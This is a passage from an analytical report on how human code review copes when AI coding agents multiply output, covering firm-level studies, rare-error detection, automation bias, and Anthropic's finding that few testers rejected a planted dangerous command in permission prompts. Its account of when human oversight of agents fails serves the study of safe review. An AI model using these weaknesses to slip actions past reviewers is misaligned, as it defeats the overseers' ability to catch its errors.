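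The objection depends on explanations helping an outsider catch a serious error in a finished change, and none of these studies tested that. They are also weak evidence about current agents, because Anderson and colleagues' participants used GPT-4o and Dhanorkar and colleagues did their interviews in the summer of 2025. Today's agents are much better at navigating a large codebase, so they probably widen the pool of qualified reviewers when the missing knowledge is in the code and the reviewer knows what to ask. But the billing expert had no particular reason to ask about the word "failed".

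Agents can help less with requirements that exist only in a contract or in someone's memory. Another developer interviewed thought people could stop reading code if they took full responsibility for the test cases and made sure these captured what the product manager or designer wanted. The scarce reviewer would then be someone who knows what the system should do, which for a payments system might be an accountant.

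## What happened to code review when agents raised the volume of code

When agents write more code than reviewers can check, a company can let the queue grow, move more people into review, or check less. Two large studies of company records show different mixtures of these responses. In one, which covered several hundred firms, review slowed and reviewers sent more work back. In the other, at a single company that set out to double its output, reviewers approved more changes without comment, and almost a third of changes ended up with no human review.

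### Slower review at hundreds of firms

Chen and Stratton, the Harvard economists, use records from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' activity. The records cover code changes, calendars, the use of AI tools, and Jira, a program where teams list tasks and mark them resolved. The August 2026 version of the paper uses about 300 million events at 718 firms, from January 2021 to March 2026.

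Firms adopted agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design. For each adopter, they measure how much output changed and subtract the change over the same months at firms that had not yet adopted. If pull requests rose 30% at the adopters and 10% at the others, the estimated effect of agents would be about 20 percentage points. The method works only if output in both groups would have changed by similar amounts without agents. Chen and Stratton think this is plausible, because the adoption date depends a lot on how long a firm takes to complete legal approval, security checks and pilots. But a firm that tightened its review rules in the month it adopted agents would still distort the estimate.

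In the August version, agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% but had no significant effect on the number of resolved Jira issues, which the economists use as a measure of finished work. They could rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. The typical issue had not become bigger either, judging by the size they predicted from its description.

A November version of the paper extends the data to August 2026 and covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026), a software developer's commentary. The table's November figures also come from Woodruff. The August figures for review time and comments come from *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (Pipeline Mag, 2026). An AI wrote that article, so its figures deserve some caution, although the paper's abstract confirms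 that review time and comments both rose.

| Change after a firm adopts agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time (November: submission to approval) | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Resolved Jira issues | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |

The new estimate for finished work is higher than the 12% that the August version ruled out. The set of firms changed between versions, and the agents improved a great deal in the added months. Agents now seem to raise the amount of finished work, though by less than half as much as they raise pull requests.

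Woodruff reports that a change waits 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and that the review then takes 58.5% longer. A higher volume of changes would explain the longer wait but not necessarily the longer review. Reviews may have taken longer because reviewers found more to object to. Pipeline Mag reports from the August version that the share of pull requests on which a reviewer asked for changes rose from 13% to 25%, although pull requests did not get significantly larger.

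One explanation is that agents produce worse drafts, which Chen and Stratton's model of software production allows for. Another, which could easily be true as well, is that firms became stricter. A junior engineer told the economists that his or her company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages.

The evidence that reviewers read more closely is weaker. The 58% increase in review time is in elapsed time, which may include many hours when the reviewer was doing something else. Some of the extra comments may also come from AI tools, which wrote 23.3% of review comments by March 2026, according to Pipeline Mag. If the 35% increase in comments includes these, and AI tools wrote almost none before, then human comments per pull request rose by only about 4%. The near-doubling in requested changes is better evidence of scrutiny, because a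 reviewer has to find a specific fault to request a change.

### Thinner review at a company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company did not cap spending on AI tools. The researchers obtained the company's records of 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, with logs of who used which tool and when.

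The company reached its target in the tenth month. Average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, about 90% of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

It is unclear how much of the doubling is due to AI. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after they began using AI, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling came in early 2026 and occurred for everyone at once, including people with no recorded AI use, so it could reflect better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated.

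The company's total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier volume while the number of people reviewing grew to 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Substantive review, in which a person leaves at least one written comment, fell from about 39% to 21%.

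People were doing more reviewing than before, which these percentages don't show. For every 100 pull requests the company produced in early 2025, it produced 310 a year later. The table applies the shares above to both numbers, and the results are approximate.

| Type of human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
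| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests, slightly more than expected from a 50% increase in reviewers. But of the 210 additional pull requests, only 26 got a review with comments. Another 96 got an approval without comments, and 88 got no response from a person.

A reviewer can read a change carefully and still approve it silently, since a small and correct change may need no comment. He and colleagues could not observe how long anyone spent reading. Still, about half of all pull requests kept getting silent approval while the typical one nearly doubled in length, which is suspicious because longer changes should give a reviewer more to ask about.

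After adjusting for size, the company's AI-written pull requests were about as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same developer in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge.

Managers could easily have missed this, because overall merge times improved while reviewed changes still took longer than before. Across all merged pull requests, the 90th percentile of time from first commit to merge rose to about 66 hours during 2025 and then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that got a substantive review, it peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise. The overall figure improved because more changes skipped the slow review queue. Late in the period, the company had begun to send some through AI review and automatic approval.

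### Why the two studies differ

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measure different things. Suppose reviewers leave five comments on each of four pull requests out of ten, and a year later leave fourteen on each of two out of ten. The average number of comments per pull request has risen 40%, which looks like deeper review, even though the share of pull requests with any comments has halved.

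At the company He and colleagues studied, the average number of human comments on a developer's pull requests also rose after the June 2025 announcement. The increase was at least about 40% in their regressions, close to the 38.6% in the Jellyfish data. But the share of pull requests with any human comment fell. The averages at the Jellyfish firms could therefore have risen even as a growing number of changes went undiscussed.

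The largest real difference is probably the size of the increase, since firms may be able to keep up with a third more work but not with three times as much. Woodruff reports that review labour rose 43.4% at the Jellyfish firms after they adopted agents. Pull requests rose 35.7%, so review labour per pull request rose about 6%. At the single company, the number of reviewers per pull request fell by half.

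The company also gave its developers a reason to write code instead of reviewing it. Its target counted merged pull requests, so a careful review added nothing to the reviewer's own count and could delay a colleague's. He and colleagues did not test whether the target had this effect, but it is consistent with their surprising finding that the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the volume of code rose. A few people reviewed far more, and an engineer can manage well over three a month. Many of the company's developers may have been able to review more but had little reason to.

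It also relied much more on automated review, with an AI tool reviewing 82% of its pull requests after June 2025. At the Jellyfish firms, nearly 80% had used such tools by March 2026, yet the tools appeared on only 10.8% of pull requests, according to Pipeline Mag. People may read a change less carefully, or not at all, if they see that an AI has already reviewed it.

The Jellyfish firms may come under the same pressure. Woodruff describes two scenarios from the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper, which simulates five years of progress. If review keeps improving at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises 341.4%. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts, but an executive who believes them has a strong reason to make review faster. Woodruff worries that companies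 will do this by letting more changes through automatically or by setting targets for time to merge. Either method would reduce time to approval, which also fell at the company that doubled its output.

### Which response is more common

The day before he read the November version, Woodruff had written that most teams respond to a flood of code by approving it with little scrutiny. He withdrew the claim because the typical firm in the data had moved people into review and become slower. Woodruff still doubts that the firms in the data are representative, since those that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most. The company with the doubling target is unusual in other ways, and He et al. treat it as close to a best case for gains from AI.

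Survey results suggest that weak review is common. In the LeadDev survey described by Kerner, 47% of respondents said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 14% reported clear and consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code, and 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. Review was the top bottleneck in that survey, which CodeRabbit sponsored. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes another survey, sponsored by Undo, in which the bottleneck had moved to debugging, understanding and maintaining code. Undo sells tools for finding the causes of software failures. Because each sponsor sells a product for the problem that its survey ranked first, it is hard to use either survey to rank the problems.

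Engineering directors describe a similar change, though their evidence is mostly anecdotal. In *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, Gergely dates the change to January 2026, when directors at many companies began to say the bottleneck was moving from coding to review. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that a director of engineering for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made much the same point in June and named verification and security as bottlenecks too.

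Automated records are more objective but less specific. O'Reilly also cites data from CircleCI, which builds and tests software for its customers, on 28 million runs of its system. Activity rose sharply on feature branches, the separate copies in which developers prepare changes, but was flat or falling on the shared main branch. Work is clearly accumulating between the two. Slow review would produce this pattern, but so would failing tests or abandoned experiments. The drop from commits to releases that Demirer and colleagues found could also have several causes.

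### What reverts and bug reports miss

Both research teams looked for signs that quality had fallen and found few. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. At the Jellyfish firms, bug reports per developer did not change significantly. These results are evidence against the idea that agents and thinner review soon lead to a wave of obvious failures, but they are much weaker evidence about rare and serious errors.

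A revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change. In the billing example above, an accountant might notice weeks later that some customers had paid twice. By then other work would depend on the faulty change, so the engineers would probably fix the problem with a new change instead of a revert. A security hole that nobody has found doesn't lead to a revert either.

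The share of changes that are reverted also stays low when the total number of changes grows faster than the number of reverts. He et al. estimate that, at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer produced 1.4 times as many reverts as before and 1.8 times as many pull requests. Reverts per pull request therefore fell, but the number of failures bad enough to undo, which is what users experience, rose.

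Even a large increase in serious errors could go unnoticed in these figures. Suppose that 2% of pull requests are reverts and that one in 2,000 causes serious harm. If thinner review doubles the rate of serious harm to one in 1,000, and engineers revert every harmful change, the share of reverts rises only to about 2.05%. No study of this kind would detect so small a rise, but a company that also merged three times as many pull requests would have six times as many serious failures.

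Bug fixes are harder to interpret. At April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests as before, a faster rise than for pull requests in general. Agents may have made old bugs easier to fix, or they may have added new ones. To find out, the researchers checked whether developers opened more fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes. They did, but they also opened more new features, by almost the same margin, so they seem to have been busier in general. The test covers only fixes by the same author within 14 days, so it would miss an error that surfaced later or that a colleague fixed.

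Bug reports depend on somebody noticing a fault and reporting it, and counting them gives a misspelt label the same weight as a lost payment. Agents may also reduce reports without reducing bugs, because an engineer who can have a small fault fixed in two minutes may not bother to record it. Woodruff points out that Chen and Stratton have no data on outages or other incidents. Because review at their firms became stricter on average, the flat number of bug reports there is weak evidence of what happens when review becomes less strict.

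A simpler explanation for the flat revert rate is that the missing reviews had not been catching much. Monperrus would expect this result, since he doubts that human review was ever good at finding deep errors. The records don't show whether this explanation is right or whether more serious errors are getting through and nobody has found them yet.

### Whether freed coders become reviewers

If agents write the code, the programmers who used to write it could review it instead. This is a good reply to the claim that reviewers are in short supply. It is strongest where reviewers most need to know the system, because the programmers who used to write, for example, a company's payments code already know that code.

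The November figures suggest that many firms are making this switch. After firms adopted agents, labour spent on coding fell 22.7% and labour spent on review rose 43.4%. The August version found no significant effect on employment, so firms do not seem to have dismissed many of the freed coders, although its estimate is consistent with a fall of up to 13.8% in engineering jobs. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff compares this with 17.2% for reviewers picked at random, but he has probably misread the paper, because the two figures add up to exactly 100%. The 82.8% figure still fits the picture of a small, separate pool of reviewers for each system.

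By a rough calculation, the time engineers save on coding could probably cover the review of twice as many pull requests, but not of the eightfold increase in code that Anthropic described in June. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) cites two estimates of weekly review time before agents were common, 3.2 hours at Google and 6.4 hours self-reported by open-source developers. If an engineer spends the Google figure of 3.2 hours on review and, by assumption, 15 hours writing code, a 22.7% cut in coding time frees 3.4 hours, and a 43.4% increase in review time uses 1.4 of them. If pull requests per developer doubled and each took as long to review as before, review would take another 3.2 hours, which the freed time would just cover. An eightfold increase would require another 22 hours, more than the 15 the engineer originally spent coding.

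Even a doubling is manageable only if engineers spend the freed hours on review, and with earlier tools they did not. In *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, Chen and Stratton sorted about 17 million Jira issues from 500 firms by type of work. They studied interactive assistants such as GitHub Copilot, before agents were widespread. Tasks that AI could speed up, mainly coding, made up 54% of an engineer's work before adoption. Adoption raised that share by one percentage point, so engineers who could code faster got more coding to do.

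The company with the doubling target seems to have followed the older pattern. Its total output of pull requests tripled while output per active developer doubled, which implies that the number of active developers grew by about half. The number of reviewers grew by the same proportion. The company had more reviewers because it had more developers, and there is no sign that a larger share of them reviewed code. Its most experienced people also added to the review queue. Senior and staff engineers opened roughly 40% more pull requests after they adopted AI, and managers, many of whom had shipped little code before, opened 86% more.

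Sometimes a company's own rules create the shortage. The junior engineer who told Chen and Stratton about the new approval requirement worked on a project where one senior engineer was the only person allowed to approve changes, and could look at the junior's work about once a week. Freeing nine other programmers from coding would not shorten that wait until the company let one of them approve changes, which would be easy if any of them knew the project well enough.

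### Open-source maintainers

Volunteer projects have no manager who can move coders into review when agents free up their time. Much of the world's shared software is open source, which means that anyone can read the code and propose a change. The maintainers who decide what to merge are often unpaid. An agent saves time for the person who submits a change, but not for the maintainer who has to read it.

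Research cited by He and colleagues finds that agent-written pull requests merge faster than others, but that projects accept fewer of them. Maintainers may be taking the simple ones quickly and closing the rest. Some fast merges may also have been reviewed only by the person who ran the agent, and a project with a single maintainer may have nobody else to review them. Osmani cites a GitHub figure that more than one in five reviews on the site now involves an agent, so a recorded review no longer means that a second person looked at the change.

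Unlike employees with output targets, volunteers can protect themselves by closing a pull request unread. The project loses a possible improvement, but its users are no less safe than before. Ignoring a report of a security flaw, however, leaves users exposed, because the flaw is already in the software they use.

AI now finds such flaws much faster than maintainers fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers (*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). About 4% of the total were therefore marked as fixed. The true share may be somewhat higher, since some reports were probably recent and the ledger can lag behind repairs.

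The 4,866 reports in this backlog describe flaws, not agent-written changes awaiting approval, and most of the work left is fixing them. A reviewer reads a proposed change and decides whether to merge it, but a maintainer who receives a flaw report has to confirm that the flaw is real, work out which versions it affects, repair it without breaking other programs that rely on the old behaviour, and publish a new release. Adding people who could only review would therefore not clear the backlog.

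Fixing reported security problems and reviewing code compete for the same few people, and agents can turn the first job into the second. If an agent sends a proposed repair with each report, a volunteer with thirty reports has to review thirty repairs instead of writing them. These repairs change the most security-sensitive parts of her code, and each one needs a closer reading than an ordinary pull request.

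## How well people catch errors when there is much to review and errors are rare

Company records leave out errors that nobody has found, but experimenters can plant errors and count how many of them people catch. The results are relevant to the third premise of the six-step argument, that reviewers cannot review more output without missing more of its errors.

As agents do more work, reviewers could miss more errors because they have less time for each change, they get tired, and serious errors become rare as agents improve. Extra reviewers would give everyone more time and shorter sessions, but serious errors would be just as rare among the changes each person reviews.

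### Too little time

CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever*, an industry study much older than AI agents, compared how fast reviewers read with how many defects they found per line. It recommends a top speed of 400 to 500 lines an hour, changes of about 200 lines and never more than 400, and sessions of less than an hour. It concludes that reviewers who go faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably aren't looking at the code at all. At the recommended top speed, 400 lines from an agent would fill a reviewer's whole session.

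These limits come from correlations, which can mislead. People read simple code quickly and find few defects in it, partly because it has few. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) has a similar problem. It compares 516 reviews in the Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. Reviewers caught more defects in reviews that took longer, but finding a defect also makes a review take longer, because the author has to fix it. Developers who had done more reviews in total caught fewer defects. The study recommends spreading the load to avoid fatigue, but these developers may also have caught fewer because they were given harder changes.

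Patent offices offer better evidence, because they set the hours an examiner gets for each application. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites research on examiners whose promotions reduced those hours. After promotion they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. Promotion changes other things too, but one would expect promoted examiners to do better work, if anything. With less time, the examiners erred towards approval, which would also fit the fall in substantive review that He and colleagues found at the company that doubled its output.

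### Fatigue during a session

In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, about two-thirds of them software developers, to review a code change made up of five short files. Two of the files each contained a planted bug, which the researchers did not mention. One bug denied a 10% discount to customers at one membership level, and the other doubled the shipping cost of orders to the UK. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the discount bug in the first file and the shipping bug in the last, or the reverse.

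Participants found the discount bug more often when it came first (34 of 56, or 61%) than when it came last (18 of 50, or 36%). The difference for the shipping bug was smaller and could easily be due to chance: 26 of 50 (52%) found it when it came first and 24 of 56 (43%) when it came last. Thirty participants found neither bug. Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so they may have missed more at the end because they were tired or because they gave the last file less time. Over 70% of participants thought the position of the bug had made no difference.

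The effect looks weaker in real projects. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and found that 56.7% of files listed first were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. Only very large pull requests have a thirtieth file, so their size may explain some of the difference. Each additional file in a pull request lowered the odds that a given file got a comment by about 8.7%, so ten more files would lower them by about 60%.

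Rahman and colleagues also found that files with more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later. Reviewers probably comment most on complicated files, which also break more often. Still, the finding is a reason to be cautious about using substantive review to measure safety, since that measure counts comments and not the errors they prevent.

Psychologists have studied fatigue mostly in simpler tasks than code review. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites one experiment in which attention to a monitoring task declined within ten minutes, and another suggesting that people stay engaged longer in more complex tasks. Many of these experiments use signals that appear briefly and vanish, so a moment's inattention is enough to miss one. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that an X-ray image stays in view until the expert moves on. The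 same is true of code. Reviewers can therefore probably stay attentive to code for longer than ten minutes.

### Rare errors

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the prevalence effect. In a typical experiment, people look at a series of images and say whether each one contains a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag, while the researcher varies how many of the images do. When targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, untrained people can miss 40% of them or more, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that at a prevalence of 2%, people look at fewer objects in each image than at 50% and decide sooner that nothing is there.

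Training does not remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners, and drivers watching for hazards. Breast screening in North America finds only three or four cancers per 1,000 women, a far lower prevalence than most laboratory experiments use.

Even a sensible reviewer could miss more dangerous changes when they are rare. Suppose something looks odd in 90% of dangerous changes and 10% of harmless ones. If half of all changes are dangerous, an odd-looking change is dangerous 90% of the time. If only 2% are dangerous, that falls to about 16%, and a reviewer who follows up every suspicion finds nothing roughly five times out of six. She may start to demand stronger evidence before she objects, and would then miss some dangerous changes. This fits the laboratory results, in which people searching for rare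 targets also raise fewer false alarms.

Checking less can be sensible when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), one AI model checked financial summaries that another had drafted. It was told that each look-up took three minutes and each missed error would waste ten hours. A complete check took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only when the stated error rate was above 4.5% (27/600). The AI reviewer did check more when the stated error rate was higher. The experiment doesn't show how people behave, but the same calculation applies to them. If a missed error wasted 200 hours, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. A reviewer who correctly judges that errors are rare may therefore still check too little if they underestimate the harm one would do.

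Boredom may be part of the problem. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time, measured how often their minds wandered, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* describes experiments that mixed a common target with a rare one in the same session, so people should have been equally alert for both. They still tended to miss the rare one more often.

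Code review resembles these mixed searches. Rahman and colleagues cite an estimate that 75% of the defects reviewers find affect how easy the code is to maintain, not whether it works. A reviewer who keeps finding confusing names and duplicated code may stay alert but could still miss a rare, serious bug, such as a change that charges customers twice.

The effect is also hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect.

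In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), combining several people's judgments reduced misses in most conditions, but not in one where targets made up 10% of the items and the average person alone missed more than half of them. A majority vote cannot correct an error that most of the voters make. Code review can do better by blocking a change if any one reviewer objects. If three independent reviewers each miss 60% of dangerous changes, a majority vote misses 65%, but the one-objection rule misses only 22%. In practice it would miss more than that, because the rarity of dangerous changes biases all the reviewers in the same direction.

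Code reviewers may not have this problem to the same degree. The classic experiments used pictures, which people judge in seconds, and the targets looked much the same each time. A code reviewer spends longer on each item and can run the program when in doubt, which should help. But a serious logical error has no typical appearance, so the reviewer may not know what to look for. An experiment that used commands instead of pictures is closer to code review.

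### What a 97% approval rate means

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve each command before running it. Users approved 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced an automated check to replace most of them. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%.

A high approval rate does not by itself prove that users are careless. Suppose that 5 of every 1,000 requests are dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejects only dangerous requests approves 99.5%, and someone who never reads the requests approves 100%. Their approval rates differ by only half a percentage point, even though the first blocks every dangerous request and the second blocks none. If users approved 97% in this example, they would reject 30 requests per 1,000, and at least 25 of those would be safe. They may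 have rejected the safe ones because they wanted the agent to do something else.

To measure how often people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. At some point in each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

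This is strong evidence that approving commands one by one is a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show why. By the fiftieth request, a tester may be tired and has also learned that the requests are nearly always harmless. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. They worked in a test environment, where losing a file wouldn't have mattered to them, so they may have been less careful than with their own projects. Anthropic also had a product to promote, but the catch rate was so low that the conclusion would hold even if the true rate were a good deal higher.

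Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. People have preferences about plans, so they have more reasons to reject a plan than a routine command. But the figure shows that the same users will say no when they are asked less often and about larger decisions.

More experienced users approve fewer individual actions. The Decoder reports from an Anthropic study that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% with experience. They also interrupt the agent more often as they gain experience, with the rate rising from 5% to 9%. They seem to be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent, which need not mean that they care less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) adds that some of the increase in sessions without manual approval may come from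 users changing a default setting they never liked. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off, so the 97% figure cannot cover requests that nobody saw.

### Missing errors that are common

People also miss errors when they are asked to look for them and the errors are common. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. The researchers wanted to know how well people could find errors using the agent's trace, a record of its steps with screenshots.

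In the opening study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once, including calculating how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this calculation gave a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

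The researchers then tried three ways of summarising the trace. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each display came with different questions, which may explain some of the gap. The specification also took the longest to use. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

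In the final study, the researchers compared the original display with one that linked the specification to the full trace. Participants judged four answers with each display, two of which were wrong. The new display cut the average time participants took to correctly reject a wrong answer from 271 seconds to 230. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the gain came from their rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one.

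The new display also raised people's average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.6 to 4.8 on a seven-point scale. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks beside each requirement contributed, because a check mark could appear even when the agent had wrongly recorded a step as complete. A study this small could miss a moderate benefit, and agents have improved since. But half of the answers were wrong and participants had about five minutes for each, so rarity cannot explain why they missed 46% of the errors.

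Automation bias is a more likely explanation. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from confirmation bias, the more general habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A reviewer who expects an agent to be right can have both biases. In one of the paper's experiments, people read long answers from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and then did their own research online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones.

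In the other experiment, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which was right 75% of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped them when the model was wrong but did not help overall. The participants lacked specialist knowledge, so the results apply more to reviewers working outside their field than to qualified ones. Still, the results suggest that extra time helps less if people spend it looking for reasons to agree.

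### How better agents can cause more harm in total

Escaped errors are harmful errors that pass review and take effect. Their number is the number of changes multiplied by the share that are harmful and by the share of those that reviewers miss. Naito uses the same formula. Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, 4% are harmful, and reviewers miss 20% of the harmful ones. Then 40 changes are harmful, and reviewers miss 8 of them. The table shows what could happen after the agents improve and people use them three times as much.

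| Changes | Harmful | Missed by reviewers | Escaped errors | Escaped errors per 1,000 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% | 20% | 8 | 8 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 20% | 12 | 4 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 35% | 21 | 7 |
| 3,000 | 0.5% | 35% | about 5 | under 2 |

In the second row, the agents make half as many harmful changes per 1,000 and reviewers miss the same share of them as before, yet 12 errors escape instead of 8. If the miss rate rises to 35%, 21 escape. To keep the total at 8 when 2% of changes are harmful, reviewers would have to miss no more than 13% of the harmful ones, so they would have to become more careful while reviewing three times as many changes.

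Whether this counts as less safe depends on the kind of harm. Even in the third row, each change is still slightly safer than before. A company might accept 21 small faults in return for three times the output, but not 21 leaks of customer data. Naito argues that the total number of errors is what matters when they can do severe or irreversible damage.

Better agents do not always lead to this result. In the last row, they improve enough to outweigh both the larger volume and the weaker review. The 35% is also an assumption. Some increase in misses is likely, because errors have become rarer and reviewers who handle three times as many changes in the same hours have a third of the time for each. But experiments on the prevalence effect usually compare sets where half of the images contain a target with sets where a tenth or fewer do, so they don't measure how much a fall in prevalence from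 4% to 2% would affect someone reading code.

### Where volume matters less

The calculation is less worrying when errors are obvious. If a page fails to load, a test or the first person who opens it will probably catch the problem, even if a tired reviewer approved the change. Subtle errors also don't all depend on the reviewer's attention in the same way. In Fregnan and colleagues' experiment, moving the shipping bug from the first file to the last had no significant effect on whether reviewers found it.

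A missed error also matters less when it is easy to undo. Under its newer system, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check on each edit, because version control keeps the earlier versions and people can review the changes later. The system checks actions that could do lasting damage, such as deleting stored data or sending it outside the company. People can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it in time, and restoring an earlier version of a file does not make a leaked password secret again.

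Reviewers do best when most of the harmful changes are in a few known places. Suppose that 48 of the 60 harmful changes among the 3,000 are in a group of 300 that affect payments, logins and customer data. If reviewers read only those 300, they have more than three times as long for each as they had with the original 1,000. Harmful changes are also less rare, at 16% of what they read instead of 2%. If reviewers miss 10% of the 48, about 5 get through, as do all 12 in the changes nobody reads. The total is 17, compared with 21 when the same people try to read everything.

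The advantage disappears if the harmful changes are more spread out. If only 30 of the 60 were among the chosen 300, reviewers would miss 3 of those and never see the other 30, so 33 would get through. In this example, reading only the 300 catches more harmful changes than reading everything if the 300 include at least 44 of the 60.

There is some evidence that companies could predict where reviewers are likely to fail. In the Chromium OS study, a statistical model used nine features of a review, such as the number of directories the change touched, to distinguish reviews that caught a security defect from reviews that missed one. Given one review of each kind, it would rank them correctly about 91% of the time. That figure may be too high, because it comes from the data used to fit the model. Every review in those data involved a security defect, so the model can estimate whether a reviewer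 would miss a defect, but not which of 3,000 new changes contain one.

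## What attentive review costs

Reading only the riskiest changes saves reviewers' time, but a company still has to pay for the remaining hours and make sure that reviewers spend them checking. Paying for the hours doesn't ensure that, because an employer can easily measure how long reviewers work but can rarely tell how attentive they are.

### The price of half an hour

Suppose a senior engineer costs her employer $100 an hour and spends half an hour reviewing an agent's change that took $2 of computing to produce. The review costs $50, or 96% of the total. Shortening it by five minutes would save about $8, more than making the computing free. These prices are illustrative, and a long agent run could cost much more than $2, but review remains the larger expense until computing passes $50 a change.

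As agents improve, catching each serious error costs more. If 1% of changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch half of them, the company pays for 200 reviews per error caught, which cost $10,000. If only 0.1% of changes contain one, the cost rises to $100,000. No payment scheme can change this, because reviewers have to read the harmless changes to find the harmful ones. A bank might pay $100,000 to avoid charging thousands of customers twice, but most software doesn't justify that expense.

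If a company can hire as many reviewers as it likes at $100 an hour, its budget is the limit, not the supply of people. Companies can often hire reviewers with general skills this way. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 experienced recruiters through a freelance website for an hour each, at an average of $40.25 an hour. For *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) recruited 475 people to check facts in AI-generated sentences.

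Even this supply ran short when the DeepMind researchers divided it. They split their raters into ten non-overlapping groups and requested 256 hours of work for each experiment. They received an average of 185 hours, because each group had only about 80 active raters. A company with a separate pool of reviewers for each system has a similar problem. Neither study varied the hourly wage, so they don't show how many more people higher pay would attract. It would probably attract very few reviewers who already know a company's payments code.

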